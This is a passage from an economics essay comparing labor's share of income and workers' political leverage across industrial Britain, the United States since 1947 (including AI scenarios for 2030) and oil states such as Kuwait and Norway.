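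Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, makes the most important challenge. He accepts Allen's wage figures and disputes only the fall in labor's share. He points out that calculating the share requires the same price index for pay and output, whereas Allen adjusted pay for the prices of what workers bought and output for the prices of what Britain produced. These prices moved differently because Britain exported cotton cloth that was rapidly getting cheaper. Between 1801 and 1840, the amount of imports that a given quantity of British exports could buy fell by 44 percent. Some of the benefit of British inventions therefore went to foreign customers.

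| | 1770 | 1800 | 1830 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker (1770 = 100) | 100 | 114 | 125 | 164 |
| Pay, adjusted for what workers bought | 100 | 109 | 114 | 155 |
| Pay, adjusted for what Britain produced | 100 | 104 | 124 | 167 |
| Labor share, Crafts | 61% | 56% | 61% | 60% |
| Labor share, Allen | 57% | 56% | 50% | 44% |
| Capital share, Crafts | 17% | 26% | 24% | 31% |
| Land's share, both | 22% | 18% | 15% | 9% |

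According to Crafts, labor's share recovered between 1800 and 1830, even though the typical worker could buy only 5 percent more in 1830 than in 1800. This is the reverse of the automated economies described earlier, where pay rises while labor's share collapses. Crafts also finds that capital's share grew mainly at the expense of land's, so income moved from the old rich to the new rich.

Crafts is right about the price indexes. Allen partly answers the objection by dividing money wages by the money value of output, which requires no price index and still shows labor's share falling from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841. They still disagree about the money value of output, for which Crafts uses newer estimates. Those estimates also have problems, since they imply that labor's share jumped from 59 to 65 percent in the 1840s and then fell back to 60. Labor's share may still have fallen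 by a few percentage points in the early nineteenth century, but the evidence for Allen's much larger fall is weak.

Both sides accept that living standards rose slowly, by about 14 percent in the sixty years after 1770 on the wage series that Crafts uses. Crafts thinks this was a good result for a country whose population was growing so fast. If real wages had responded to population growth as they did in earlier centuries, they would have fallen by about a quarter by 1820.

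Averages also hide what happened to particular trades. When machines took over spinning, yarn became plentiful and handloom weavers became scarce. Their pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, and their number grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. As the power loom spread, their pay fell back to 75 pence by 1830, and only 43,000 weavers were left by 1850. Their experience closely resembles the algorithm-bound path in Restrepo's model, in which workers who do bottleneck tasks earn high wages until those tasks are automated.

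### Votes, unions and strikes

Parliament widened the right to vote in three steps. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, give the effects on the electorate:

| Reform Act | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1832 | Raised the electorate to 813,000 and left about 23 million people without a vote |
| 1867 | Raised the electorate from 1.4 to 2.5 million and gave workers a majority in every urban constituency |
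| 1884 | Doubled the electorate again |

The 1832 Reform Act mainly helped the middle classes, so workers' gains in voting rights began with the 1867 act. By then real wages were about a third higher than in 1830. Labor's share of output was near its lowest point according to Allen and roughly unchanged according to Crafts. By the 1884 act, wages were higher still, and on Allen's figures labor's share was rising too. Workers' political power therefore grew alongside their real wages, but so did many other things, including cities, literacy and trade unions.

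The vote brought material gains. About 40 percent of ten-year-olds attended school in 1870, when Parliament committed itself to universal education, and all of them did by 1900. Between 1906 and 1914, Liberal governments introduced state pensions and health and unemployment insurance. Taxes rose from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, although the First World War caused part of that increase.

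Workers also used their votes to make strikes easier. Parliament had banned unions in 1799 and 1800, lifted the ban in 1824 and restricted them again in 1825. In 1842, up to half a million workers struck against wage cuts, and many of them also demanded the vote, but hunger, troops and arrests ended the strike without political reform. After many workers gained the vote in 1867, politicians needed their support. Parliament gave unions legal status in 1871, legalized peaceful picketing in 1875 and protected union funds from employers' lawsuits in 1906.

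Absolute resources still affected how long a strike could last. London's dockers had almost no savings when they walked out in 1889, but large donations from Australia helped feed their families for about five weeks, until the employers agreed to pay sixpence an hour. Like air traffic controllers today, the dockers also had leverage far beyond their share of national income, because ships needed workers to unload them.

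### How a low share can increase leverage

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a rich elite gave the vote to the poor, who would use it to tax the rich, because the poor could threaten a revolution and the vote was the only believable way to appease them.

An example with round numbers shows how their model works. A country has 90 poor people and 10 rich ones, and it produces 100 a year, of which the poor earn 40. Now and then, perhaps after a war or during a slump, the poor have a chance to revolt. A revolution always succeeds, but it permanently destroys half of output, so the poor would share 50 a year and the rich would get nothing. The government can tax incomes at up to 40 percent before people hide their wealth in untaxed activities, and it divides the revenue equally among everyone. At that rate the poor keep 24 of their earnings and receive 36 from the government, for a total of 60.

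The poor would prefer 60 a year to a revolution that brings them 50. But the elite can't credibly promise to keep paying, because it has no reason to continue once the danger has passed. Suppose the poor have a chance to revolt in one year out of twenty, and value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's. A promise to pay only when they threaten revolt is then worth about 43 a year to them, so they revolt. Giving them the vote prevents this, because they are the majority and can set the tax themselves even in years when they can't threaten revolt.

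If the poor could revolt in three years out of five, the elite would have to pay most of the time, so the same promise would be worth about 53 a year and the poor would accept it without the vote. A well-organized working class may therefore be less likely to win democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became a full democracy.

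The poor have leverage in this model because their share is low. If they earned 60 of the 100, a revolution would make them poorer, and the elite could safely ignore them. Their absolute income makes no difference, because if everyone's income doubled, every amount in the example would double and everyone would make the same choices. A falling share can therefore strengthen workers' threat to revolt even as it weakens their threat to strike.

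The effect has limits, because if the poor earned only 20, even the vote would bring them just 48 a year, and they would revolt anyway. Absolute income also matters when it changes suddenly. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *A Theory of Political Transitions* that the threat of revolution is strongest in recessions, when people have less to lose.

The model's more serious weakness is that it assumes the poor can win. A low share gives people a motive to revolt but not the means. The Chartists, a mass movement for the vote, campaigned through the 1830s and 1840s, when real wages were low and labor's share was, on Allen's figures, falling. Parliament rejected their petitions and did not extend the vote again until 1867. British workers did have some leverage because employers, the army and the tax collector depended on them, whereas the government of an oil state might not depend on its citizens.

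### Evidence for the threat, and other explanations

Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first Reform Act, told Parliament that its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution." There had been serious unrest for two decades. In the Swing riots of 1830, farm workers across southern England destroyed the threshing machines that had taken away their winter work.

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, used these riots to test whether fear affected the outcome. They compared the number of riots within 10 kilometers of each of 244 English constituencies with the results of the 1831 election. Candidates who supported reform did better where there had been more riots nearby. Only a small minority had the vote at the time, so this is good evidence that the threat changed the minds of some people with power.

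Members of Parliament seem to have had other motives as well. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, studied the House of Commons vote on reform of March 22, 1831. Peaceful campaigning and mass support played an important part. Some members also backed reform because their own counties stood to gain seats. Violent unrest in towns had some influence, but rural unrest had none. Reform survived by a single vote, so even a small influence could have decided the result.

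Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution also led to reform outside Britain, in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

Acemoglu and Robinson consider three rival explanations. One is that Enlightenment ideas persuaded the elite that excluding most people was unjust. They object that these ideas had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, but countries reformed at very different times, usually after unrest. They accept that changing values explain votes for women much better, since the suffragettes broke windows and planted bombs but never threatened a revolution.

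Another explanation is competition between parties. In 1866, the Conservative Benjamin Disraeli helped to defeat a Liberal reform bill, and a year later he passed a more radical one, perhaps hoping that the new voters would be grateful. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the act increased the number of voters by 145 percent in the towns, where the Conservatives were weak, and by only 45 percent in the counties, where they were strong. This difference is the best evidence against a simple bid for votes. The Conservatives also lost the next election, but that is weak evidence of Disraeli's intentions, because he may have misjudged the voters.

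The middle classes may also have wanted workers as allies in taxing the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson find little sign of this in Britain, where one leading opponent of reform warned that democracy would enable "the poor to tax the rich."

The threat of revolution explains the 1832 Reform Act better than the later ones. A sharp economic downturn preceded the 1867 act, and in July 1866 a crowd tore down the railings of Hyde Park in London. The unrest was alarming but far from a revolution, and party rivalry probably mattered more than it had in 1832.

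Acemoglu and Robinson also say that inequality peaked at about the time of the reforms. In the series they use, the Gini coefficient for England and Wales rose from 0.40 in 1823 to 0.63 in 1871 and fell to 0.44 by 1901. The series comes from Jeffrey Williamson. Allen notes that other historians have since rejected Williamson's evidence that pay had become more unequal, so the series supports Acemoglu and Robinson's model less strongly than it seems to.

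### Landowners: a falling share with rising rents

Workers' wages and political power both rose in the second half of the century, so it is hard to tell which measure mattered. Landowners are a more useful test because their share of income fell for about a century while their rents were still rising.

Land's share of national income fell from 22 percent in 1770 to 9 percent in 1860. Crafts's growth rates imply that output grew about 4.5-fold in those ninety years, so total rents still rose by about three-quarters. According to Allen, real rents per acre kept rising slowly until the depression that began in 1873, then leveled off and slumped.

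| | Land's share of income | Real rents | Political event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1815 | About 16% | High | Parliament restricts grain imports |
| 1846 | 10–12% | Still rising | Parliament votes to repeal the Corn Laws |
| 1911 | Lower still | Well below their peak | Parliament Act limits the House of Lords |

The Corn Laws kept cheap foreign grain out of Britain, which raised food prices and therefore farmland rents. Landowners lost this protection about thirty years before their rents fell, so their high incomes had not been enough to save their most valuable policy. This suggests that their share of income was a better guide to their political power than the amount they received.

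The Parliament Act of 1911 followed a fight over the 1909 budget, which included new taxes on land. Under the Act, the House of Lords, where landowners dominated, lost its power to block tax bills and could only delay most other laws. By then landowners' rents and their share of output had both fallen, so the Act doesn't show which of the two measures better explains their defeat.

The case for the share therefore rests on the repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which is not conclusive evidence. Land's share had already fallen by about a quarter when landowners won the strict Corn Law of 1815. If a falling share weakens a group politically, the effect must be slow, which makes it hard to separate from the effects of the many other changes in the period. The 1832 act had given seats to industrial towns. Manufacturers had organized a national campaign against the Corn Laws, partly because expensive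 food put pressure on wages. The failure of the Irish potato crop in 1845 made it much harder to defend a tax on bread. Some landowners also had less to lose, since they now earned money from mines, railways and city property.

Most of the politicians who repealed the Corn Laws were landowners, so losing the policy didn't mean losing control of the government. Repeal split the Conservative party, but its landowners kept much of their influence over rural elections because voting was public and a tenant who voted against the landlord risked losing the farm. The secret ballot of 1872 weakened this influence by hiding tenants' votes, and the Reform Act of 1884 gave the vote to many farm workers. Both changes would have reduced landowners' political power whatever happened to their incomes.

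The falling share had a clearer effect on landowners' leverage over investment. Allen estimates that landowners saved about 14 percent of their rents and capitalists about 20 percent of their profits. Combined with the income shares, these rates imply that landowners supplied about 40 percent of the country's savings in 1780 and only 11 to 16 percent in 1860, depending on whose estimate of profits is right. Landowners had more money to invest in 1860 than in 1780, but a much smaller part of what Britain built depended on their decisions. The calculation overstates the loss for landowners who also owned mines or railways, because it counts their profits from these as capital income.

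Political power also affected rents. From the 1870s, railways and steamships brought cheap American grain to Europe, and British farmland lost much of its value because Britain no longer taxed grain imports. German landowners, who were still strong in government, joined with heavy industry to win a new grain tariff in 1879. British landowners had enjoyed high rents for a generation after losing their tariff, but they couldn't get it back when grain prices fell.

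## The United States since 1947

Labor's share of US business output fell from 63.9 percent in early 2000 to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, though the amount workers receive is still rising. British landowners were in a similar position in the mid-nineteenth century. American unions have also lost most of their members, which raises the question of whether workers' weaker position is a cause or a result of their falling share.

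### The official figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates labor's share by dividing the pay and benefits of everyone who works in nonfarm businesses by the value of what those businesses produce. The measure covers about three-quarters of GDP, leaving out farms, government, nonprofit organizations and housing. Self-employed people don't pay themselves a wage, so the Bureau assumes they earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector.

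*U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips 2026) charts the whole series, which peaked at 66.2 percent at the end of 1960. The figure for 2000 comes from Popular Information's *a new low for american workers*. The newest data are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a November 5 release that revised the figures back to 2021. It gives the share only for the third quarter, but its indexes of labor costs and prices imply the figures marked "about" in the table.

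| Period | Labor share |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1960 (peak) | 66.2% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| 2017 average | About 56.5% |
| First quarter of 2026 | About 54.0% (first reported as 53.7%) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 53.4% (first reported as 52.8%) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% |

The third-quarter figure is therefore a record low, even though it is higher than the 52.8 percent first reported for the second quarter. The Bureau will revise it on December 8. A week after the November revision, Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, still used the old figure in *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality* (2026). EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Barr said the share had stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001.

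Output per hour has grown by 2.2 percent a year since 1947, which compounds to more than a fivefold increase. Labor's share of output has fallen over that time, but if it started between 60 and 65 percent, hourly pay must still be about four and a half to five times as high as in 1947, measured against the prices of what businesses produce.

The Bureau's indexes show how this has worked since 2017:

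| | Change, 2017 to third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Output per hour | +21.9% |
| Hourly pay, adjusted for output prices | +14.3% |
| Hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices | +10.8% |
| Labor share | −6.3% (from 56.5% to 53.0%) |

Real pay rose about half as much as productivity. The falling labor share explains roughly two-thirds of that gap. The rest arose because consumer prices, which workers pay, rose 37 percent in this period, while output prices, which businesses receive, rose 33 percent. Crafts found the same kind of mismatch in Allen's British figures.

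Over the latest year, real hourly pay rose 1.0 percent and productivity rose 2.1 percent. Labor's share of output fell by 1.6 percent, or a little under one percentage point, according to *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a page in FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database.

Revisions can erase changes this small. In September, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported that real hourly pay fell 0.1 percent over the year to the second quarter, but the revised figure is a rise of 1.1 percent. There is good evidence that labor's share is falling, but the summer's reports that real pay had stopped growing were premature.

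A Commerce Department measure is lower still. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that workers will probably receive less than half of US income in 2026, which hasn't happened in any other year since 1929. This measure compares employees' pay with all income in the country, including the rental value of homes. It doesn't count any of self-employed people's earnings as pay, so crossing 50 percent has no special meaning.

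AI can't have caused most of the fall in labor's share since 2000, because about two-thirds of it had happened by 2017. In *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the recent productivity gains mainly to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment. He thinks labor's share could fall below 50 percent if profits remain concentrated in a few firms. In the 1990s, a handful of technology companies also took the early gains, but cheap software then spread through the economy and wages rose.

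### Depreciation, relabeled pay and retained profits

Some of the income that doesn't go to workers only replaces worn-out trucks and obsolete software. Subtracting this depreciation raises the labor share from 54 to 64.3 percent, according to Platypus Economics, a newsletter by the economist Justin Wolfers. Even this net share is low by historical standards.

Relabeling wages as profit affects the trend more. The owner of a small consulting firm is both worker and shareholder, and can often reduce taxes by taking less of the firm's income as salary and more as profit. This lowers labor's measured share even though the same person receives the money. Wolfers cites research by Matt Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, who found that such reporting choices, together with changes in the legal form of businesses, explain about a third of the measured decline in labor's share in recent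 decades.

Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income*, argues that even the real part of the decline is no cause for alarm. Long writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. The argument is that income lost to wages doesn't necessarily go to shareholders. These are the increases between the first quarters of 2015 and 2026, before inflation:

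| Type of income | Increase |
|---|---|
| Dividends and interest paid by private firms | 52% |
| Wages and salaries | 68% |
| Taxes on production and imports | 87% |
| Rental income, including the value of living in one's own home | 92% |
| Corporate profits after tax | 113% |
| Profits that companies kept | 168% |

Dividends and interest grew more slowly than wages, and companies kept most of the growth in profits, which they could spend on equipment and research. Long thinks this is what the country needs.

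This is a fair point about leverage through spending, since owners can't buy a house or fund a lawsuit with money their company has kept. But retained profits still make shareholders richer, and executives and large shareholders invest them without asking anyone else. In Long's own figures, retained profits rose by 60 percent relative to wages and salaries in eleven years, which suggests that control over investment moved further away from workers.

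The shift also affects how much different families can spend. Wolfers cites Treasury estimates that the top 10 percent of families receive about two-fifths of labor income and four-fifths of capital income, while the top 1 percent receive a tenth of labor income and more than half of capital income. If those proportions stay fixed, the bottom 90 percent lose about 40 cents of every dollar that moves from pay to profits. A five-point fall in labor's share, which Wolfers considers a conservative estimate, would cost them about 2 percent of national income, or $600 billion a year.

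### Whether the falling share raised wages

Autor and Kausik argue that the fall in labor's share of output helped American workers. They estimate that it accounted for 15.7 percent of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019.

They start from the identity that the wage equals the labor share times output per hour. They assume competition and constant returns to scale, so output per hour depends only on capital per hour, *k*, and on the technology, which they describe by its labor share, λ. The wage is highest where the direct loss from a lower labor share balances the gain from higher output. For instance, if every one-percentage-point cut in the labor share raised output by 2 percent, the wage would peak at a labor share of 50 percent.

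To find out where real economies stand, Autor and Kausik fit a CES production function to 66 years of US data and 26 or 27 years of data for Japan, Britain and nine other European countries. Their formula for the percentage change in the wage when the labor share rises by 1 percent is

1 − λ × ln *k* × (1 − (α₁/2) × (1 − 2λ) × ln *k*)

where ln is the natural logarithm and α₁ depends on the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.92 for the United States. The result for the United States is −2.40, so a 1 percent fall in the share raises wages by 2.4 percent. The effect has the same sign in all twelve countries, and is smallest in Italy and largest in Denmark.

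The US labor share in their data fell by about 0.1 percent a year. Multiplying this by 2.40 gives the historical estimate of 0.24 percentage points of wage growth a year, out of a total of about 1.5. In the other eleven countries, the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they estimate reduced wage growth by about 6 percent.

The formula's serious flaw is that it uses the logarithm of *k*, which depends on the unit of money. The US result implies about $181 of capital for each hour worked in a year, if the labor share is 62 percent. The logarithm is 5.2 if that capital is measured in dollars (181) but −1.7 if it is measured in thousands of dollars (0.181). With α₁ unchanged, switching to thousands changes the result from −2.4 to about +2.0. A 1 percent fall in the labor share would then lower wages by about 2 percent instead of raising them by 2.4 percent.

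The problem is easiest to see when the elasticity is exactly 1, close to their estimate. Output per hour is then proportional to *k*^(1−λ), and the labor share λ that maximizes the wage is 1/ln *k*, if that value is between 0 and 1.

| Unit for capital per hour | *k* | Wage-maximizing labor share | Change in wage if the share falls from 60% to 59% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cents | 18,100 | 10% | +8.5% |
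| Dollars | 181 | 19% | +3.6% |
| Thousands of dollars | 0.181 | 100% | −3.3% |

All three rows describe the same economy. Re-estimating α₁ in the new units would change the numbers but probably not the sign. For the result in thousands of dollars to be negative again, the elasticity of substitution would have to be below about 0.1, far below the range of 0.5 to 1.5 that Autor and Kausik cite. They convert yen, kronor and pounds into euros to make the other eleven countries comparable, but those countries' results then depend on the euro, just as the US result depends on the dollar.

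Trammell's objection to Korinek and Suh's prediction of low wages also applies here. In both cases, a change in technology shifts weight from labor to capital, and the calculated effect on output depends on how the economist measures a unit of each. The actual rise in output depends on how much more cheaply machines do the work they take over, which economists can't infer from the size of the capital stock. Autor and Kausik mention the possibility of "so-so" automation, Daron Acemoglu and Restrepo's term for machines that replace workers but barely raise productivity. Autor and Kausik's formula can't distinguish it from automation that raises productivity more.

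The 15.7 percent is also open to question because Autor and Kausik treat total factor productivity (TFP) as separate from the labor share. Statisticians calculate TFP as the growth in output left over after accounting for extra capital and labor. If automation raised output for a given amount of capital and labor, the gain would already appear in TFP, and the formula would attribute to automation growth that came from another source. Their components add up to within about 1 percent of actual wage growth, but this is weak support because TFP and additional capital make up most of the total.

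A technology can lower labor's share and raise wages at the same time, as many other models also show, but the twelve-country estimate adds no reliable evidence that this happened in the United States.

Autor and Kausik are more concerned about political power than about wages. They warn that a low labor share could endanger democratic government if workers own little capital, as in many mineral-rich countries, though not in Norway.

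### Whether workers lost power first

Stansbury and Summers (2020) propose in *Declining Worker Power and American Economic Performance* that labor's share fell because workers lost bargaining power. Many firms earn more than they would under perfect competition, for example because they have a famous brand or a process that rivals can't copy. Economists call this extra profit a rent. Workers with bargaining power can take some of the rent as higher pay. When they lose that power, the rent goes to shareholders and labor's share falls, even if technology and the prices customers pay stay the same.

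Stansbury and Summers estimate workers' part of these rents by adding up the extra pay that workers get, compared with similar people, for belonging to a union, working at a large firm, or working in a high-paying industry such as mining or telecommunications. Among nonfinancial corporations, this extra pay fell from 11 percent of net output (output after depreciation) in 1987 to 6 percent in 2016. The five-point loss is large enough to explain the entire fall in the net labor share in that sector. Since labor receives about two-thirds of net output, the loss equals 7 or 8 percent of pay.

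They then compare 53 industries. Labor's share fell most and profits rose most in the industries where workers' rents fell most. Rents predicted these changes better than market concentration, the extent to which a few large firms dominated an industry. Part of the correlation with rents is automatic, because rents are part of pay and anything that cuts pay relative to output tends to lower both rents and labor's share. The comparison with market concentration is more informative, though concentration is an imperfect measure of firms' power over prices.

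Unemployment provides separate evidence. Unemployment and inflation both fell, whereas a rise in firms' monopoly power should have increased both by leading firms to restrict output and raise prices. Cheaper and less organized labor fits these declines better, since it encourages firms to hire. Stansbury and Summers also found larger falls in unemployment in industries where workers had lost more power.

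Their account contradicts Autor and Kausik's explanation of American wages. If labor's share fell because shareholders took rents that workers used to receive, pay ended up lower than it would otherwise have been, as Autor and Kausik accept. The two mechanisms could have operated in different industries. Wolfers cites work by Joachim Hubmer and Restrepo in which large firms automate and take customers from smaller ones that employ more people for each dollar of sales. Labor's share then falls even though no firm has become less generous with pay.

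The lost-power explanation does not fit the timing well. More than a third of private-sector workers belonged to unions at the peak in the 1950s. By 2000 about 9 percent did, yet labor's share was still 63.9 percent. Most of the fall in the share came later, while membership slipped from 9 to 6 percent. Stansbury and Summers can partly answer this objection because they count more than union membership as worker power. Since the 1980s, the extra pay that workers get at large firms has shrunk by about a third. Shareholders have pressed managers to cut labor costs, and companies have outsourced jobs such as cleaning and security. The very tight labor market of the late 1990s may also have propped up pay for a while. But even on this reading, labor's share fell decades after unions lost power.

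Real wages rose even as American workers lost leverage over their employers. Strikes have become much rarer since the 1950s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 470 stoppages of at least 1,000 workers in 1952, 5 in 2009 and 33 in 2023. A count of strikes isn't a direct measure of leverage, since a union that employers fear may never need to strike. But together with the decline in union membership and in the extra pay union members earned, it shows that workers became less able to gain by withholding work. In Restrepo's model, workers lose that leverage because machines can replace them. American workers instead became less able to stop work together, and most employers still couldn't operate without them in 2026.

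Phillips calls the labor share "a barometer" of the relative power of labor and capital. That fits Stansbury and Summers's account, in which the labor share responds to changes in bargaining power. If they are right, taxing profits and paying the money to workers would restore workers' income but not their bargaining power. Stansbury and Summers instead suggest more support for unions and other forms of collective bargaining, and they doubt that breaking up large firms would do much to reverse the trend.

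### Unions and lawmakers

Unions also turn income into political influence. They collect small payments from many people and use the money to lobby legislators, inform members and get them to vote. Without such an organization, a worker whose pay has doubled still has one vote and little reason to follow a committee hearing.

In *Reducing Unequal Representation* (2021), Michael Becher and Daniel Stegmueller tested whether union membership affects how members of the US House of Representatives respond to rich and poor constituents. They used surveys of about 223,000 people to estimate what richer and poorer residents of each district thought about bills before Congress, and compared these opinions with how the district's representative voted. They counted the union members in each district from administrative records. Where membership was one standard deviation higher, representatives' responsiveness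 to poor constituents was six to eight percentage points higher. Representatives responded about equally to rich and poor in districts with strong unions and favored the rich elsewhere.

Unions might be stronger in places whose politicians already care about the poor. To account for this, Becher and Stegmueller controlled for local economic and political conditions, and also used history and geography to predict where unions would be strong. The result held, though such methods cannot rule out every other difference between districts.

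*From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box* (2018), by James Feigenbaum, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Vanessa Williamson, examines the political effects of right-to-work laws, which weaken unions by letting employees in unionized workplaces refuse to pay union fees. It compares neighboring counties on opposite sides of a state border, where only one of the states had passed such a law. The laws reduced the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 3.5 percentage points and turnout by 2 to 3 points. Fewer working-class people served in state legislatures and Congress, and state policy became more conservative.

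Many workers vote Republican, so a lower Democratic vote doesn't necessarily mean that workers have less power. The declines in turnout and in the number of working-class officeholders are better evidence of lost influence. The border comparison controls well for local economic conditions, but less well for a statewide political shift that might have produced the law.

Neither study measured the effect of labor's share or of real wages. Both found differences between places within the same national economy, so the national labor share can't explain those differences. The studies suggest that political leverage depends heavily on organization, which can decline while pay rises and before labor's share falls. Voters can also organize in other ways. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), a backlash against the rapid AI buildout helped swing the November 2026 midterm elections, when many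 towns also voted against data centers, even though labor's share was at a record low.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Barr expects AI's effect on the labor share to depend on competition. Many small businesses could share the gains if AI becomes a cheap commodity, as the internet did, but if a few companies dominate, more income will go to their owners. According to IANS's *US* (2026), Barr also mentioned workers' bargaining power as a factor and said that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far.

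*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues), published by Anthropic's research institute in September 2026, models the next four years and divides workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, who hold management, professional, sales and office jobs, are exposed to AI. Workers in all other occupations, such as construction and food service, are not. In the model, AI takes over some tasks and makes people faster at others. Displaced workers must look for jobs elsewhere, which takes time.

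The tasks are gross complements, with an elasticity of 0.5, so cheaper office work raises demand for everything machines can't do. The paper gives the main results, and State of AI's *Anthropic Modeled the Future AI Economy* (2026) reports further figures from the paper's tables. All figures except the labor share compare 2030 with AI to 2030 without it.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
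| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Labor share (60% today) | Slightly lower | About 56% | 45% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | Slightly lower | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +34% |

Korinek and colleagues use a broader measure than the Bureau does, so their 45 percent isn't comparable with the Bureau's 53 percent. The same proportional fall would lower the Bureau's figure to about 40 percent. In the substantial scenario, the share falls by four points in four years, nearly as much as in the four decades after 1980.

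In the extreme scenario, as in the models of full automation, capital income grows much more than labor income. Capital income is 81 percent higher than it would have been without AI, while total labor income is only 0.5 percent higher. But nearly 12 percent of the workforce is unemployed, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), so fewer people share that labor income. If unemployment would otherwise have been about 4 percent, people who still have jobs earn about 10 percent more on average. The real wage rises and labor's share falls by a quarter, but one can't tell from either number that almost one in five cognitive workers is out of work.

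These results depend on how quickly the economy can add capital. When AI takes over tasks, firms want more computers, and if supply responds slowly, the owners of existing capital earn more. In the model's long run, companies can always build more machines, so the return on capital goes back to normal and the gains go to wages. Korinek and colleagues assume a fairly quick response because most of the new capital is computing equipment. If the response is half as strong, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21 percent higher than without AI, but the average wage is 9 percent lower. Whether the average real wage rises or falls by 2030 therefore depends on an assumption about how quickly data centers can be built, while the labor share falls in all three main scenarios.

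Whether cognitive workers mainly lose pay or jobs depends on how fast employers can cut wages. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjust freely, these workers' pay ends up 42 percent lower, but only 2.6 percent of them are unemployed. If wages are rigid, their pay ends up 3 percent higher, but 24 percent are unemployed. A union that defended cognitive workers' wages would therefore protect members who kept their jobs at the expense of those who lost them.

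Bargaining power would shift from office workers to electricians and builders. Office workers could hardly threaten to quit with so many unemployed people able to replace them. Electricians and builders would be scarce, and a strike by them could hold up the data centers. Their gain would not show up in labor's falling share of national output, and it would last only until robots could do their work. The model excludes rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030.

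Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's future abilities and use, and the median answers produce roughly the "substantial" scenario. The scenarios hardly differ before 2028, so today's low labor share doesn't indicate which one the country is following.

In the extreme scenario, keeping cognitive workers' incomes at the level they would have had without AI would cost about 9 percent of GDP. Everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off. The model leaves out politics, so it can't predict whether the government would pay. When Chinese imports displaced American factory workers, most received little compensation. Cognitive workers might do better because they hold 62 percent of American jobs and would still be a very large group of voters after many had lost their bargaining power at work.

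## Oil states: high incomes without labor leverage

In several oil states, citizens live well although their work produces little of the national income. Pumping oil takes few people, and since the 1970s most of the profit has gone to governments, which can pay citizens out of it. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government is funded mainly by resource income and needs little tax or work from its citizens. "Rent" here means income from owning something scarce. The resource curse is the broader claim that natural wealth tends to harm a country's economy or politics.

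### Kuwait and Norway

Kuwait and Norway both produce about $100,000 of output a year for each citizen, but they differ in who does the work, who pays for the government and who controls it.

| | Kuwait | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | About 5 million | About 5.6 million |
| Citizens | About 1.5 million | About 5 million |
| Output per resident | About $32,000 | About $87,000 |
| Output per citizen | About $100,000 | About $100,000 |
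| Fuel exports as a share of GDP, 1995 | 46% | 13% |
| Labor share implied by those exports | 36% | 58% |
| Main source of state revenue | Oil (about 90%) | Taxes |
| National parliament | Dissolved in May 2024 | Elected by men and women since 1913 |

The export figures come from Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). The labor shares are rough estimates that assume the oil's owner receives all the value of fuel exports and workers receive two-thirds of the rest of output. Labor's share is therefore two-thirds of 54 percent in Kuwait and two-thirds of 87 percent in Norway.

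Output per citizen overstates what Kuwaitis receive, because part of it goes to migrants' wages and government savings. The official labor share is misleading too. About four in five employed Kuwaitis work for the government, and statisticians count their salaries as pay for work, though much of the money is oil income that the state distributes through jobs. If the government doubled those salaries, labor's share of output would rise without anyone's work becoming more useful.

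Labor's share of output can fall without workers losing power, as happened in Norway in 2022. European gas prices soared that year, and Norway's nominal GDP grew by almost a third. Labor's share dropped steeply, but Norwegians could vote and strike just as before. One year is too short, though, to show how a permanently low share would affect workers' power.

The two countries also differ in who controls investment. Norway's oil fund holds about $2 trillion. It publishes all its investments, and parliament oversees how much the government spends from it, normally about 3 percent of the fund a year. Outsiders estimate Kuwait's fund at about $1 trillion, which is more per citizen than Norway's, but Kuwaiti law forbids officials to disclose its size to the public. Kuwaitis may be richer on paper than Norwegians but have far less say over how their wealth is spent.

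### The people who do the work

Foreigners make up about 70 percent of Kuwait's residents and about four-fifths of its workers. They build the roads, staff the shops and hospitals, and clean and cook in private homes. For citizens, the private economy is a little like an automated one, since it would keep running if most of them stayed home. A private employer has little reason to pay a Kuwaiti much more than a migrant who can do the same job. Similarly, no worker in Restrepo's model can earn more than the cost of the compute that would do the same work. Kuwaitis can earn more than migrants because the government employs most of them and tops up the pay of many who work for private firms.

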